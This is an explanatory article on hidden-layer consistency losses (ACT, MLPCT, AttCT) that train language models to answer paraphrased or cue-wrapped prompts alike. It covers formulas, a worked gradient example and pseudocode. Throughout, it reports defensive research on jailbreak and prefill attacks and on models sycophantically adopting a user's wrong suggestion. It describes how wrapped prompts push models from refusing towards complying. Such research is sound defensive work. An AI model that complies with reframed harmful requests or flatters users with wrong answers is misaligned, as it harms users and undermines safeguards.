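# Hidden-layer alignment losses for making language models robust to paraphrase

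## Why rewording changes a model's answers, and where a loss can act

A hidden-layer alignment loss is a training penalty meant to make a language model robust to rewording. It penalizes differences between the model's internal activations for two prompts that call for the same answer, such as "Who wrote *Middlemarch*?" and "*Middlemarch* is the work of which novelist?" A person who can answer one of these questions can answer the other, but a language model, a program that writes text by predicting it one small piece at a time, may get one right and the other wrong. A test that uses only one of the wordings will not reveal this inconsistency.

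In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on paraphrased questions from two factual and two mathematical benchmarks. They discarded paraphrases that failed automatic checks of meaning and turned off random sampling, so that any change of answer came from the wording. Average accuracy usually changed by less than five percentage points, but results on individual questions changed much more. Qwen3 1.7B, a small open model, had the same accuracy on TruthfulQA for the original wordings as for its majority answer across all wordings, yet the grade (correct, incorrect or not attempted) differed between the two on 23% of the questions. Some of these differences were between incorrect and not attempted, and the rest were gains on some questions that cancelled losses on others. Larger models and models that reasoned at length before answering were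 more consistent, but rewording still changed some of their answers.

In *Hallucination-R1*, Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to reword questions so that they keep their meaning but make another model fail. On questions from the SimpleQuestions dataset that GPT-5 had answered correctly, a single rewording produced a wrong answer about 10% of the time, and at least one of five did so for 26% of questions. The rewordings were designed to cause errors rather than taken from ordinary users, and a language model judged whether they kept the original meaning.

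Other evidence suggests that rewording matters less. *Invariant Features in Language Models* (Dasgupta, Tanvir and Zhong, 2026) starts from the observation that models are strikingly robust to paraphrase. In *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026), rewording 262 scenarios produced no statistically reliable change in how often four models acted first for a living being. But that is an overall rate, which can stay steady while many individual answers change, as the TruthfulQA figures show.

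### Inside the model

A model cuts a prompt into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers (16 in Llama 3.2 1B, 32 in Llama 3.1 8B). Each layer has two parts. The first, attention, moves information between positions. For each token, it computes weights over the tokens in the prompt and mixes in their content according to those weights. The second, the MLP (multilayer perceptron), is a small network that processes each position separately. Both parts add their output to a running vector at each position, called the residual stream. The value of this vector after a given layer is the token's hidden state, or activation. After the last layer, a final step converts the last token's hidden state into a probability for every possible next token.

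Attention in these models is causal, so each token can draw only on itself and earlier tokens. Only the last token's hidden state can therefore reflect the whole prompt, which is why Dasgupta and colleagues use it to summarize the prompt. Causal attention also means that text added after a word cannot change that word's hidden state.

Rewording changes the tokens, their order or both, which shifts the hidden states, often without harm. In one harmful case, from a 3-billion-parameter model, Yu and colleagues measured at each layer how strongly the hidden state favoured the first token of the right answer over that of the wrong one. With the original question, the preference for the right answer grew in the later layers, but with the paraphrase it drifted to the wrong answer. Across their tests, the rewordings that caused failures were similar to the harmless ones in length and grammatical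 complexity, and what makes a rewording harmful remains an open question.

Some evidence links consistent answers to similar hidden states. In *Flip-Flop Consistency* (2025), training a model to answer consistently across prompt variants made its final-layer states just before the answer more similar on 10 of 11 datasets. Cosine similarity, which measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction, rose by only 0.040 on average. This correlation also doesn't establish whether making the states more similar would make the answers more consistent.

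### How training changes the weights

Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller, targeted set of examples. It needs a loss, a single number that falls as the model's behaviour approaches what the trainer wants. The gradient of the loss gives the rate at which the loss changes as each weight in the model increases. An optimiser uses the gradient to adjust the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, then repeats this on new examples.

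Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) reduces the computing resources needed for training. The original weights stay frozen, and training adjusts only small matrices whose products are added to those weights. Switching off the added matrices restores the original model, which is convenient for consistency training. In *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026) do this to get both the target states and the trainable states from a single copy of the model.

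### Two places to enforce sameness

Cross-entropy, the usual fine-tuning loss, is high when the model gives low probability to the tokens of the desired answer. It does not compare how the model processes different wordings of the same prompt. A trainer can add a loss that does, using either the model's outputs or its hidden-layer activations.

Output-level consistency training works on answers or token probabilities. *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought* (Chua, Rees and colleagues, 2024) introduced Bias-augmented Consistency Training (BCT). In BCT, the model first answers the reference prompt, the phrasing that serves as the target. Fine-tuning then teaches it to give the same answer to the variant prompt. Prompt perturbation consistency learning (PPCL) instead penalises divergence between the output probabilities for the two phrasings. *Prompt-Robust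 Language Models* (Sadrieh and Štefánik, 2026) reproduced PPCL alongside a hidden-state method. Both BCT and PPCL allow any hidden states that produce a suitable output.

Gautam and colleagues compare three hidden-layer targets for matching, which are the attention weights, the MLP's internal activations, and the residual stream. Activation Consistency Training (ACT) matches the residual stream by squared error, and this changes the model differently from matching its outputs. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) trained Gemma 3 4B on pairs of prompts that differed only in whether a user's wrong suggestion was added to the question. BCT, which matches outputs, drove the hidden states of the two prompts further apart, while ACT barely lowered BCT's loss. Both methods made the model less likely to go along with the suggestion.

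Most hidden-layer losses fit one general form:

$$L_{\text{total}} = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda \cdot \frac{1}{|S|\,|P|} \sum_{\ell \in S} \; \sum_{(i,j) \in P} d\big(h_{\ell,i}(\text{variant}),\; h_{\ell,j}(\text{reference})\big)$$

Here $h_{\ell,i}$ is the hidden state of token $i$ after layer $\ell$. In words, the total loss is the task loss plus a weight times the average distance between variant and reference states, over chosen layers and chosen pairs of tokens. Every slot is a decision for the trainer:

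- the task loss $L_{\text{task}}$, usually cross-entropy on correct answers, which some methods leave out;
- the weight $\lambda$, which sets how much the penalty counts against the task;
- the set of layers $S$, from a single one to all of them;
- the token pairs $P$, which say which token of the variant answers to which token of the reference (a method may instead pool several tokens into one vector and compare those);
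- the distance $d$, for instance squared error or cosine distance;
- the reference state, which may come from the original model and stay fixed, or from the model in training and move with it.

The prompts are also a design choice. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) define the penalty more abstractly, as the expected distance between the values of some function of the model under two perturbations of an input. They treat the perturbation as much a design decision as the distance and the function.

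A model could minimize the penalty alone by producing identical hidden states for every prompt, which would be useless. Dasgupta and colleagues therefore define a representation as invariant if paraphrases are close together and prompts with different meanings are far apart. The formula includes only the first condition. The task loss indirectly enforces some of the second, and contrastive methods such as CoIN (Contrastive Instruction Tuning) add it explicitly.

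### Three kinds of prompt pair

Studies of consistency use three sorts of prompt pair, and their results are easy to confuse.

A paraphrase expresses the same request in different words. The two *Middlemarch* questions share only the title and the question mark, which appear at different positions in each. Some other paraphrases have no words or punctuation in common.

Alternative task templates are prewritten prompts into which a dataset's items are inserted. Sadrieh and Štefánik print eight templates for one item, which asks why somebody could not see a cinema screen. One reads "Select the most plausible cause", and another reads "I am hesitating between two options. Help me choose the more likely cause". The item's text stays the same across templates, but the instructions around it change, and the layout and the order of the answer options may change too. Results from comparing templates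 therefore mix sensitivity to wording with sensitivity to format.

A wrapped prompt adds a misleading cue or framing to the reference, as in "I think it was Charlotte Brontë. Who wrote *Middlemarch*?" *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* (2026) uses the set-up from the BCT work, in which the reference is a multiple-choice question and the variant adds a cue towards one answer. Jailbreaks, which reframe a harmful request so that the model will not refuse it, are also wrapped prompts. Wrapped prompts usually, but not always, keep the original words. For example, one of Africa and Mani's references is an instruction to find the greatest common divisor of 56 and 21, but in the variant the user proposes 14 and asks whether that is right.

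Much of the best evidence on hidden-layer losses comes from wrapped prompts, which contain the reference prompt word for word. This evidence may not apply to paraphrases for several reasons, the simplest being that their tokens are harder to match. Each shared token in a wrapped prompt has an obvious counterpart in the reference, but with a paraphrase somebody has to decide whether "wrote" corresponds to "work", to "novelist" or to nothing.

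Handling paraphrases may also require a model to learn something different from what it learns to handle wrapped prompts. It can handle a wrapped prompt by ignoring part of the text, but a paraphrase has no such part to ignore. Chua and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 to ignore a user's suggested answer, and the training carried over to several cues it had not covered. It did not help when the model judged which of two texts was better. Swapping the order of the texts changed the verdict in 51% of cases before training, 49% after it, and 48% after control training without cues. The researchers tentatively suggest that the training didn't help because this bias involves no added text to ignore. The same is true of a paraphrase, but the experiment matched outputs rather than hidden states, so it is only indirect evidence about alignment losses.

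Because of causal attention, a hidden-state loss on shared tokens can have nothing to correct when two sequences differ only in text added at the end. Gautam and colleagues explain this for prefill attacks, in which an attacker writes the opening words of the model's reply. The shared tokens all come before the added ones, so their hidden states are identical in the two sequences at the start of training. The same holds when a cue follows the question and the loss covers only the question's words. A paraphrase usually differs from the reference early on, so its later hidden states do differ.

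A wrapped pair also has a natural target, since trainers can select clean prompts on which the model already behaves well. Two paraphrases have no such ranking. Faghih and colleagues found many questions that a model got wrong in the original wording and right in a paraphrase, and pulling the paraphrase towards the original in those cases would spread the mistake. Consistency training can do harm even when the prompts are wrapped. Africa and Mani tested seven consistency methods on models with deliberately induced faults, and each method increased sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user who is wrong, more often than it reduced it.

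### How studies measure robustness

For templates, the main measure is the best-to-worst prompt gap, which is the score with the most favourable template minus the score with the least favourable. After ordinary fine-tuning on one template per dataset, Sadrieh and Štefánik's Llama 3.2 1B scored 0.629 with the best template and 0.210 with the worst on Rouge-L, which measures overlap with the expected answer from 0 to 1. Across the methods they tested, a gap of 40–57% of performance remained after training. Worst-case figures grow as more wordings are tried, as GPT-5's rise from 10% to 26% illustrates, so gaps measured over different numbers of prompts are not directly comparable.

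The biased-response rate (BRR) is how often a model gives the wrong answer that a wrapped prompt suggests. Chua and colleagues use the same initials for "biased reasoning rate", which is how often the model picks the suggested wrong answer minus how often it picks that answer without the cue. For GPT-3.5 and a plain user suggestion, training reduced their figure from 23 percentage points to 3. They also report a BRR ratio, the value after training divided by the value before, which was 0.14 in this case. A model that rejected every suggestion would also score well, so in training they sometimes suggested the right answer.

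Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of adversarial prompts that get a model to do what the attacker wants, such as give instructions it would otherwise refuse to give. A model could bring ASR to zero by refusing everything, so Irpan and colleagues also report the share of harmless but suspicious-looking requests that the model still answers.

Accuracy on unaltered tasks, such as the multiple-choice exam MMLU, shows whether training has damaged other abilities. Evaluations of robustness should also measure correctness, because a model can become more consistent while becoming less accurate. Choi (2025), in *RoParQ*, fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on paraphrased multiple-choice questions and measured how much its accuracy varied across three wordings of each question. Consistency and accuracy both improved on general knowledge questions. On mathematics questions, the average standard deviation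 across wordings fell from about 0.26 to 0.20, but accuracy also fell, from 73.8% to 68.5%.

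## One training step, from a prompt pair to a weight update

ACT, which Irpan and colleagues introduced in October 2025, is a simple form of the general loss. It compares every layer, measures the difference as squared error, holds the reference fixed and leaves out the task loss. ACT is a useful base case because methods such as those of Gautam and colleagues keep this structure and change what they compare or how they measure the difference.

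Irpan and colleagues designed the method for wrapped prompts, which add text to a reference prompt. In one of their examples, the reference is a question about what 2 + 2 is, with 4 as option A and 5 as option B. The variant adds a sentence before the same question, to the effect that a math expert usually answers B. Training should make the model process the question in the variant as it already does in the reference.

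### The motive: activation patching

ACT grew out of activation patching, a technique for finding which internal states cause a behaviour. *PatchLens* (2026) explains it with three forward passes, or runs of a prompt through the model's layers. In the first, the model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris", and the researcher saves its hidden states. In the second, it completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". In the third, the researcher reruns the Colosseum prompt but replaces the state at one layer and position with the one saved from the first pass. If the output shifts towards "Paris", the inserted state was enough to produce that answer. If nothing changes, the relevant information was somewhere else.

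*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) distinguishes two directions of copying. "Noising" copies states from a corrupted prompt into a run on a clean one, which shows what the normal behaviour depends on. "Denoising" copies clean states into a corrupted run, which shows which states are sufficient to restore the behaviour. The two can give different results. If a behaviour needs two components at once, corrupting either one breaks it, but restoring only one does not bring it back.

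ACT imitates denoising, with the reference as the clean prompt and the variant as the corrupted one. Before training, Irpan and colleagues tested whether the reference's states were sufficient to change the model's response to the variant. They padded the prompts to equal length, recorded the model's states on the reference, and used them to overwrite its states on the variant at every layer. Overwriting all the layers together avoids restoring only one of two necessary components. Their paper describes patching every token position in the prompt, whereas a summary post by Irpan, Turner and colleagues describes patching only the tokens that both prompts share at the end. They did not patch the response in either account. With patching, Gemma 2 2B gave in to the user's wrong suggestion less often.

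They treat this test as a simulation of a model with zero alignment loss on the prompt. The simulation is imperfect because training changes weights that the model keeps using as it writes its response, and patching does not change them.

Patching is also impractical as a defence because it requires the reference prompt when the model is used, and a jailbreak doesn't include a plain version of the request. ACT needs the reference prompt only during training. Irpan and colleagues write that it "effectively bakes activation patching into the model's weights".

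### The loss

The trainer first puts both prompts into the model's chat template, the fixed text that marks where a user's message begins and ends and where the reply starts. It then finds matching positions in the two prompts. Irpan and colleagues use the shared suffix, the longest run of identical tokens at the end of both prompts. In the arithmetic example, the suffix covers the whole question and the closing part of the template.

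The shared suffix can be much shorter. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (Shah, Brinkmann and Angell, 2026) pairs harmful requests with jailbreak rewrites that end in different words, so the two prompts share only about six final tokens, all from the template. An ACT step can therefore also run on a pair of paraphrases, although it may have only a few positions to compare.

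The model with its initial weights then processes the reference, and the trainer stores the residual-stream states. The model in training processes the variant. The loss is the average squared distance between the two sets of states:

$$L_{\text{ACT}}(\theta) = \frac{1}{|S|\,|P|} \sum_{\ell \in S} \; \sum_{(i,j) \in P} \Big\| h^{\theta}_{\ell,i}(\text{variant}) - \operatorname{sg}\big[h^{\theta_0}_{\ell,j}(\text{reference})\big] \Big\|^2$$

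- $\theta$ stands for the model's current weights and $\theta_0$ for its weights before training.
- $h_{\ell,i}$ and $h_{\ell,j}$ are hidden states, as in the general loss, and the superscript shows which weights produced them.
- $S$ is the set of all layers, and $P$ is the set of matching positions. Tokens $i$ and $j$ are the same piece of text, but a cue at the front of the variant pushes $i$ further along.
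- $|S|$ and $|P|$ are the sizes of those sets, so the fraction turns the sum into an average.
- $\|\cdot\|^2$ means subtracting the vectors entry by entry, squaring each difference and adding up the squares.
- $\operatorname{sg}$ is the stop-gradient, which makes the optimiser treat the reference state as a constant.

Before the first update, $\theta$ equals $\theta_0$, so the two runs differ only in their prompts. The loss at this point measures how far the cue alone moves the hidden states.

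Published versions of this loss differ in scale. Irpan and colleagues sum the squares within each vector, then average over layers and positions. Sukratii, in *ACT Sycophancy Checkpoints*, follows them in summing the squares. Shah and colleagues sum within each vector and also over layers and positions, while Africa and Mani use mean squared error, which averages over all three. A hidden state in Llama 3.1 8B has 4,096 entries, so summing the squares gives a loss 4,096 times as large as averaging them. Africa and Mani use the same loss multiplier as Irpan and colleagues, $10^{-4}$, but it doesn't give the same strength of penalty at these different scales.

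The ACT target comes just before the reply begins, so the formula contains no answer and the compute per example doesn't grow with the length of the reply. BCT instead trains on generated answers, which can be hundreds or thousands of tokens long for a model that reasons at length.

Preparing the data may still require generating responses. For jailbreaks, Irpan and colleagues generated responses to both prompts in each pair and kept only the pairs in which the model refused the plain request and complied with the jailbreak. That left 830 to 1,330 pairs, depending on the model. Gautam and colleagues applied the same kind of filter to 400 harmful requests, each with four wrappers. They kept 175 requests for Gemma 3 4B but only 65 for Qwen3 4B, which already refused almost everything.

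### A two-dimensional example

Suppose hidden states had two entries instead of thousands, and there were only one layer and one matching position. The reference state is $r = (3, 4)$ and the variant state is $h = (4, 3)$. The difference $h - r$ is $(1, -1)$, so the squared distance is $1^2 + (-1)^2 = 2$.

The gradient of a squared distance with respect to $h$ is twice the difference:

$$g = 2(h - r) = (2, -2)$$

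Increasing the first entry of $h$ would raise the loss, and increasing the second would lower it. Gradient descent moves against the gradient. With a step size of 0.25, the new state is

$$h - 0.25\,g = (4, 3) - (0.5, -0.5) = (3.5, 3.5)$$

After the step, the difference between the vectors is $(0.5, -0.5)$ and the squared distance is 0.5. The difference has halved, so the squared distance is a quarter of what it was. The stop-gradient kept the reference fixed.

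A step size of 0.5 would put $h$ exactly on $r$, and any larger step would overshoot it. A step size of 1 would move $h$ to $(2, 5)$, where the squared distance is 2 again, and anything above 1 would leave the two states further apart than at the start.

### Training moves weights, not states

An optimiser can change only the weights used to calculate a hidden state, not the state itself, as the example does. Backpropagation works backwards from the loss through the layers to calculate how each trainable weight affects the loss. A weight in an early layer affects the states after every later layer, so its gradient combines contributions from the distances measured at all of them.

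Irpan and colleagues trained only the attention weights, to save memory. The cue can reach the shared tokens only through attention, because the MLP does not move information between positions.

Changing weights has side effects, which a small extension of the example makes visible. Suppose the layer produces its state by multiplying an input vector by a matrix of weights. Let the input be $x = (1, 0)$ for the variant and $(0.8, 0.6)$ for the reference. One gradient step of size 0.25 on the matrix changes the state of any other prompt, with input $x'$, by

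$$\Delta h' = -0.25\,(x \cdot x')\,g$$

Here $x \cdot x'$ is the dot product, which measures how much the two inputs overlap. For the variant it is 1, and the state moves to $(3.5, 3.5)$ as before. For the reference it is 0.8, so the reference's state also moves, by $(-0.4, 0.4)$. If the model processed the reference again, it would produce $(2.6, 4.4)$ rather than $(3, 4)$. The loss still uses the stored target $(3, 4)$, so it does not measure this drift. The state of a prompt with input $(0, 1)$ would not move, because that input has no overlap with the variant's.

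Real models have many layers and are far from linear, but they have the same problem. Shah and colleagues counter it with a second loss term that uses an ordinary, harmless prompt as both reference and variant. The term starts at zero and grows only if the model's states on such prompts drift from their original values. Applied to the reference in the toy example, it would be 0 before the step and 0.32 after. Shah and colleagues report that the extra term recovers some of the usefulness the model loses in training, though the benefit was greater for BCT than for ACT.

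They also measured how ACT changed the states by subtracting the original model's states at the shared suffix from the trained model's, layer by layer, and averaging the differences over prompts. Adding this average vector to the states of the original Qwen3 8B made it refuse jailbreaks, and subtracting it from the trained model's states made that model comply again. Adding a moderate amount of the vector caused almost no refusals of harmless requests, but the largest amount they tried made the model refuse about 21% of them. In this case, the many small weight changes together shifted the states in roughly the same way across prompts.

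That result comes from jailbreak rewrites, which all tend to push the model from refusing towards complying. Paraphrases of ordinary questions don't share an effect like this, so a model may have to learn many different corrections for them.

### Pseudocode and caching

Written out, the procedure is short:

```
# Once, before training
for reference, variant in pairs:
    i, j = shared_suffix(variant, reference)
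    target = states(initial_model, reference)[all_layers, j]
    save(variant, i, target)

# Training
for variant, i, target in saved_examples:
    h = states(model, variant)[all_layers, i]
    distance = sum_over_entries((h - target)^2)
    loss = 0.0001 * mean_over_layers_and_positions(distance)
    backpropagate(loss)
    update_weights()
    reset_gradients()
```

For simplicity, the code updates the weights after every pair, whereas Irpan and colleagues used batches of four or eight. Africa and Mani read the states by attaching a forward hook (a small function that copies a layer's output as the model runs) to each layer. They also clip the gradient, shrinking it whenever its overall length exceeds 1, so that one unusual pair can't cause a very large update.

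The first loop is possible because the reference states come from weights that never change. Shah and colleagues compute these states once and cache them, so each training step needs only one forward and one backward pass, both on the variant. Africa and Mani instead run both prompts at every step.

Caching saves computation when training goes over the same pairs several times (three in Africa and Mani's experiments) or when several variants share a reference, as in Irpan and colleagues' jailbreak data. If the trainer goes through the pairs once and every variant has its own reference, caching only moves the reference passes to an earlier stage. Caching also means the initial model need not be in memory during training.

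The storage needed for the cached reference states depends on the number of tokens and prompts. In Llama 3.1 8B, the states for one token have 32 layers times 4,096 entries, or about 260 kilobytes at two bytes per entry. Six template tokens take 1.6 megabytes per prompt, which is trivial for a few hundred pairs. With a shared suffix of 50 tokens and 4,000 prompts, the size of the sycophancy set that Gautam and colleagues used, the cache would grow to about 52 gigabytes. It may then be easier to recompute the reference states at each step with the LoRA matrices switched off.

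## Which layers, and which part of each layer, are matched

ACT's cache of reference states grows large because ACT compares the residual stream after every layer. Researchers have also tried comparing only a single layer, and comparing attention weights or activations inside the MLP instead of the residual stream. They disagree about the best depth, partly because they used different kinds of prompt pair, and partly because some varied the layers where they measured the loss while others varied the layers whose weights they trained.

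### Where to measure and where to train

Suppose a model has 32 layers and the loss compares only the hidden states after layer 16. Those states depend on the weights of layers 1 to 16, so the gradient reaches only those weights. If the loss compares only the states after layer 32, the gradient reaches every layer. To train only the top layers with that loss, the trainer has to freeze the lower ones.

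If the trainer freezes layers 1 to 16 but still measures the loss at all 32 layers, the variant's hidden states at those 16 layers cannot change. Their distances from the reference add a constant to the loss and nothing to the gradient, so removing them would not change the gradient's direction.

Irpan and colleagues compared ordinary ACT on Gemma 2 2B with a version that updated only the weights in the second half of the layers. They used wrapped prompts in which a user suggests a wrong answer. Updating all layers gave an F1 score of 0.612, and updating only the second half gave 0.600. This score is the harmonic mean of how often the model avoids sycophancy and how often it answers unaltered MMLU questions correctly. The model with all layers updated avoided sycophancy more often (64.0% against 60.0%) but was slightly less accurate on MMLU (58.6% against 60.0%). Each F1 score falls outside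 the other's confidence interval, although the two intervals overlap.

Irpan and colleagues conclude that the circuitry behind sycophancy is not confined to the later layers. Their result supports training the early layers, though only by a small margin. It does not establish where to measure the loss, because a loss measured only in the last half of the layers could still have trained the early ones.

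The patching test that motivated ACT also compared patching every layer with patching just one. Gemma 2 2B avoided sycophancy 49% of the time with no patching, 65% with clean states copied into layer 20 alone, out of 26, and 86% with clean states copied into every layer. Irpan and colleagues explain that more thorough patching leaves the cue fewer ways to influence the answer. When the model writes its reply, attention in each layer reads the prompt's states at that layer, so if only layer 20 is patched, the reply can still pick up the cue from the layers below. With every layer patched, the model still failed 14% of the time, which they attribute to factual errors or to the model attending to the cue once it had started to reply.

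This test does not predict how well a loss at layer 20 would work. Patching replaces the state at layer 20 and leaves the layers below unchanged, whereas a loss at layer 20 trains every layer up to that point and could remove the cue's influence well before layer 20. Layer 20 is also the only single layer with a reported score, so the comparison favours many layers over one but does not show which single layer would be best.

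### Matching the MLP or the attention weights

A penalty on the residual stream does not distinguish differences introduced by attention from those introduced by an MLP. In June 2026, Gautam and colleagues proposed a separate loss for each. MLP Consistency Training (MLPCT) compares activations within the MLP, and Attention Consistency Training (AttCT) compares attention weights.

The MLP in these models first expands each token's vector. In Llama 3.1 8B, for instance, it goes from 4,096 entries to 14,336. It then shrinks the result back to the original size and adds it to the residual stream. MLPCT compares the expanded vector, just before it shrinks:

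$$m_{\ell,t} = \sigma\big(W_{\text{gate}}\,x_{\ell,t}\big) \odot \big(W_{\text{up}}\,x_{\ell,t}\big)$$

Here $x_{\ell,t}$ is the input to the MLP of layer $\ell$ for token $t$, and $W_{\text{gate}}$ and $W_{\text{up}}$ are weight matrices. The function $\sigma$ leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and brings large negative ones close to zero. The symbol $\odot$ denotes entry-by-entry multiplication, so each entry of the first factor controls how much of the corresponding entry of the second gets through. Gautam and colleagues treat the resulting entries as features the MLP has detected in its input.

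The loss is the average cosine distance between the two prompts' feature vectors:

$$L_{\text{MLPCT}} = \frac{1}{|S|} \sum_{\ell \in S} \left( 1 - \frac{1}{n} \sum_{t=1}^{n} \cos\big(m^{\theta}_{\ell,t}(\text{variant}),\; m^{\theta_0}_{\ell,t}(\text{reference})\big) \right)$$

The symbols $S$, $\theta$ and $\theta_0$ mean the same as in ACT's loss. Here $n$ is the number of tokens that the two prompts share, and $t$ indexes them in matched order. The loss is 0 when every pair of vectors points in the same direction.

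Gautam and colleagues freeze the MLP weights and apply LoRA to the attention matrices $W_Q$, $W_K$, $W_V$ and $W_O$. $W_Q$ and $W_K$ determine how strongly one token attends to another, $W_V$ determines what content moves between them, and $W_O$ writes the result back to the residual stream. Training can therefore change only what attention adds to each token's representation. The loss drops when the frozen MLP responds to the variant as the original model's MLP did to the reference.

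AttCT compares the attention weights themselves. Each layer has several attention heads, which are copies of the attention mechanism with their own weights. For each token, a head produces a probability distribution over the tokens it can attend to. AttCT penalises the difference between the distributions for the two prompts:

$$L_{\text{AttCT}} = \frac{1}{|S|} \sum_{\ell \in S} \frac{1}{H} \sum_{k=1}^{H} \frac{1}{n} \sum_{t=1}^{n} \operatorname{JSD}\big(A^{\theta_0}_{\ell,k,t}(\text{reference}),\; A^{\theta}_{\ell,k,t}(\text{variant})\big)$$

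$H$ is the number of heads, and $A_{\ell,k,t}$ is the distribution that head $k$ of layer $\ell$ produces for token $t$. JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence. It compares two distributions, $P$ and $Q$, with their average, $M$:

$$\operatorname{JSD}(P, Q) = \tfrac{1}{2} \sum_i P_i \ln\frac{P_i}{M_i} + \tfrac{1}{2} \sum_i Q_i \ln\frac{Q_i}{M_i}, \qquad M = \tfrac{1}{2}(P + Q)$$

Suppose a head spreads its attention evenly over two words of a question, giving each 0.5. When a cue precedes the question, the head gives the cue 0.5 and each word 0.25. The average distribution is 0.25 for the cue and 0.375 for each word, and the divergence is about 0.22. Its maximum is $\ln 2$, or about 0.69, which occurs when the two distributions have no tokens in common. The more familiar Kullback–Leibler divergence, measured from the second distribution to the first, would be infinite here because the first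 gives the cue no weight.

Matching attention weights constrains where each token gets its information, but not what that information is. Two prompts could have identical attention patterns while the attended tokens carry different content. Attention matching also requires a closer correspondence between the two prompts. MLPCT needs a counterpart for each token it compares, while AttCT also needs counterparts for the tokens those tokens attend to. Wrapped prompts have all of these counterparts except for the cue, but a paraphrase that reorders a sentence and replaces half its words may lack both kinds.

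### How the three targets compare

All of Gautam and colleagues' tests used wrapped prompts or similar additions to a conversation, and the sycophancy tests give the clearest comparison of the internal targets. They trained five models of 4 to 27 billion parameters and used Chua and colleagues' version of BRR. On held-out questions, an average of 1.9% of the original BRR remained after training with AttCT, 4% with ACT and 19% with MLPCT. On MMLU questions, 3% remained with ACT, 8.5% with AttCT and 10% with MLPCT. The order also varied between models. On Llama 3.1 8B, all three methods reduced BRR on MMLU from 0.202 to below 0.02, and MLPCT's figure was slightly lower than the others. The methods differed more on other kinds of attack.

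AttCT's success is somewhat surprising given the earlier experiments. Gautam and colleagues first hypothesized that jailbreaks work by drawing attention away from the request and towards the wrapper. They added wrappers to harmful requests that a model refused in plain form, then compared the cases where the model complied with those where it refused. In Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B, harmful wrappers did draw attention away from the request, but by about the same amount whether or not the model complied.

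They then sampled 100 replies per model to a single wrapped request. In Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, a simple linear classifier could tell from the residual stream or the MLP's output whether a reply would comply. This is partly unsurprising because they read the states at the first, third, fifth and tenth tokens of the reply, when a refusal may already be under way. Removing selected attention heads reduced compliance on held-out jailbreaks, while scaling the heads' output or shifting their attention had weak and inconsistent effects. Attention therefore seems to play a causal part in jailbreaks, even though the total attention on the wrapper does not predict the outcome. AttCT constrains every head's full attention distribution, which is much more specific than the total.

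The choice of JSD rests on weaker evidence than the choice of target. Gautam and colleagues ran seven candidate attention losses for 5,000 steps and compared their training curves. The candidates included squared error on the attention weights, squared error on attention's output, and a penalty based on how widely attention was spread. The loss values differed by four to five orders of magnitude, with the squared-error losses in the hundreds and JSD staying near 0.01. JSD also converged most smoothly and was about the same size at every layer. The loss on attention's output was the least stable and grew exponentially in the later layers. These are good reasons to expect JSD to be easy to train with, but Gautam and colleagues report no BRR for the other six losses, and a loss with large values may only need a smaller weight.

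### What happens when the loss covers fewer layers

Gautam and colleagues also varied the set $S$ in both new losses, using Gemma 3 4B and wrapped sycophancy prompts. This changes where the loss is measured, whereas Irpan and colleagues' ablation changed which layers the loss could train.

| Layers in the loss | MLPCT: BRR (0.532 before training) | AttCT: BRR on MMLU (0.517 before training) | AttCT: sycophancy rate on Anthropic's test set |
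|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.070 | 0.005 | 76.6% |
| Last half | 0.092 | 0.010 | 73.4% |
| Last quarter | 0.108 | below 0.001 | 71.4% |

Applying the MLPCT loss to all layers reduced BRR by 87%, compared with 83% for the last half and 80% for the last quarter. Gautam and colleagues conclude that sycophancy involves the whole stack of layers. But applying the loss to only the last quarter kept most of the reduction, probably because its gradient still reached the attention weights in the layers below.

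AttCT did best when the loss matched only the last quarter of layers, but the differences in BRR are tiny. Changing the set of LoRA matrices moved AttCT's BRR from 0.005 to 0.026, about four times the gap between all layers and the last quarter, and Gautam and colleagues attribute that change to likely variation between batches. The options differ more clearly on Anthropic's test set, where 50% would mean no sycophancy. The untrained model scored about 90%, and the rate fell steadily as the loss was concentrated on later layers. Gautam and colleagues suggest that the useful signal in attention patterns is in the late layers.

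Weighting the layers unequally had little effect. The formulas for the two schemes tested, linear and exponential decay, give later layers more weight. MLPCT's BRR was 0.070 with equal weights, 0.072 with exponential decay and 0.074 with linear decay. AttCT's BRR on MMLU was 0.022 with both schemes and 0.005 with equal weights. Dropping the early layers had helped AttCT, so emphasising the late layers should also have helped if they carried most of its useful signal. This conflict is another reason not to rank these options by BRR on MMLU.

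Every set of layers in these tests included the last one, and neither weighting scheme favoured early layers, so the results can't show whether matching only the first half or a middle band would have been enough. Other choices made a larger difference than the choice of layers. Adapting all four attention matrices instead of two reduced MLPCT's BRR to 0.036, and replacing cosine distance with squared error raised it to 0.164.

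Giving every layer the same weight also doesn't guarantee that each influences the loss equally. ACT averages squared distances over layers, so if those distances are larger in the late layers, those layers dominate the total. AttCT and MLPCT largely avoid this problem because JSD and cosine distance are bounded.

### Do the three losses make the same correction?

ACT, MLPCT and AttCT might differ so little on sycophancy because they change the model in much the same way. On Gemma 3 4B, training with any one of them also lowered the other two losses, while training with BCT, which matches outputs, did not lower the three losses in the same way. The three fall together partly because attention weights and MLP activations are calculated from the residual stream, so making the residual stream more alike tends to make them more alike too.

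Gautam and colleagues compared the original Gemma 3 4B with versions trained by each method, using 300 MMLU questions with a wrong suggestion. As Shah and colleagues did for ACT, they averaged the change in activations between the original and the trained model, in this case at the last prompt token. This gives one direction of change for each method at each point in the model. As a control, they also fine-tuned the model on ordinary instructions with no consistency loss.

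At layer 13, the directions for ACT, MLPCT and AttCT were similar, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.75 in the attention output and 0.79 in the MLP output. The control's direction was much less similar. BCT's was nearly unrelated at layer 13 and pointed partly the opposite way at layer 28, with cosines between −0.22 and −0.45. For the three hidden-layer methods, a linear formula could also predict the change in the MLP output at layer 13 from the change in the attention output. For the control, it explained only 20% of the variation.

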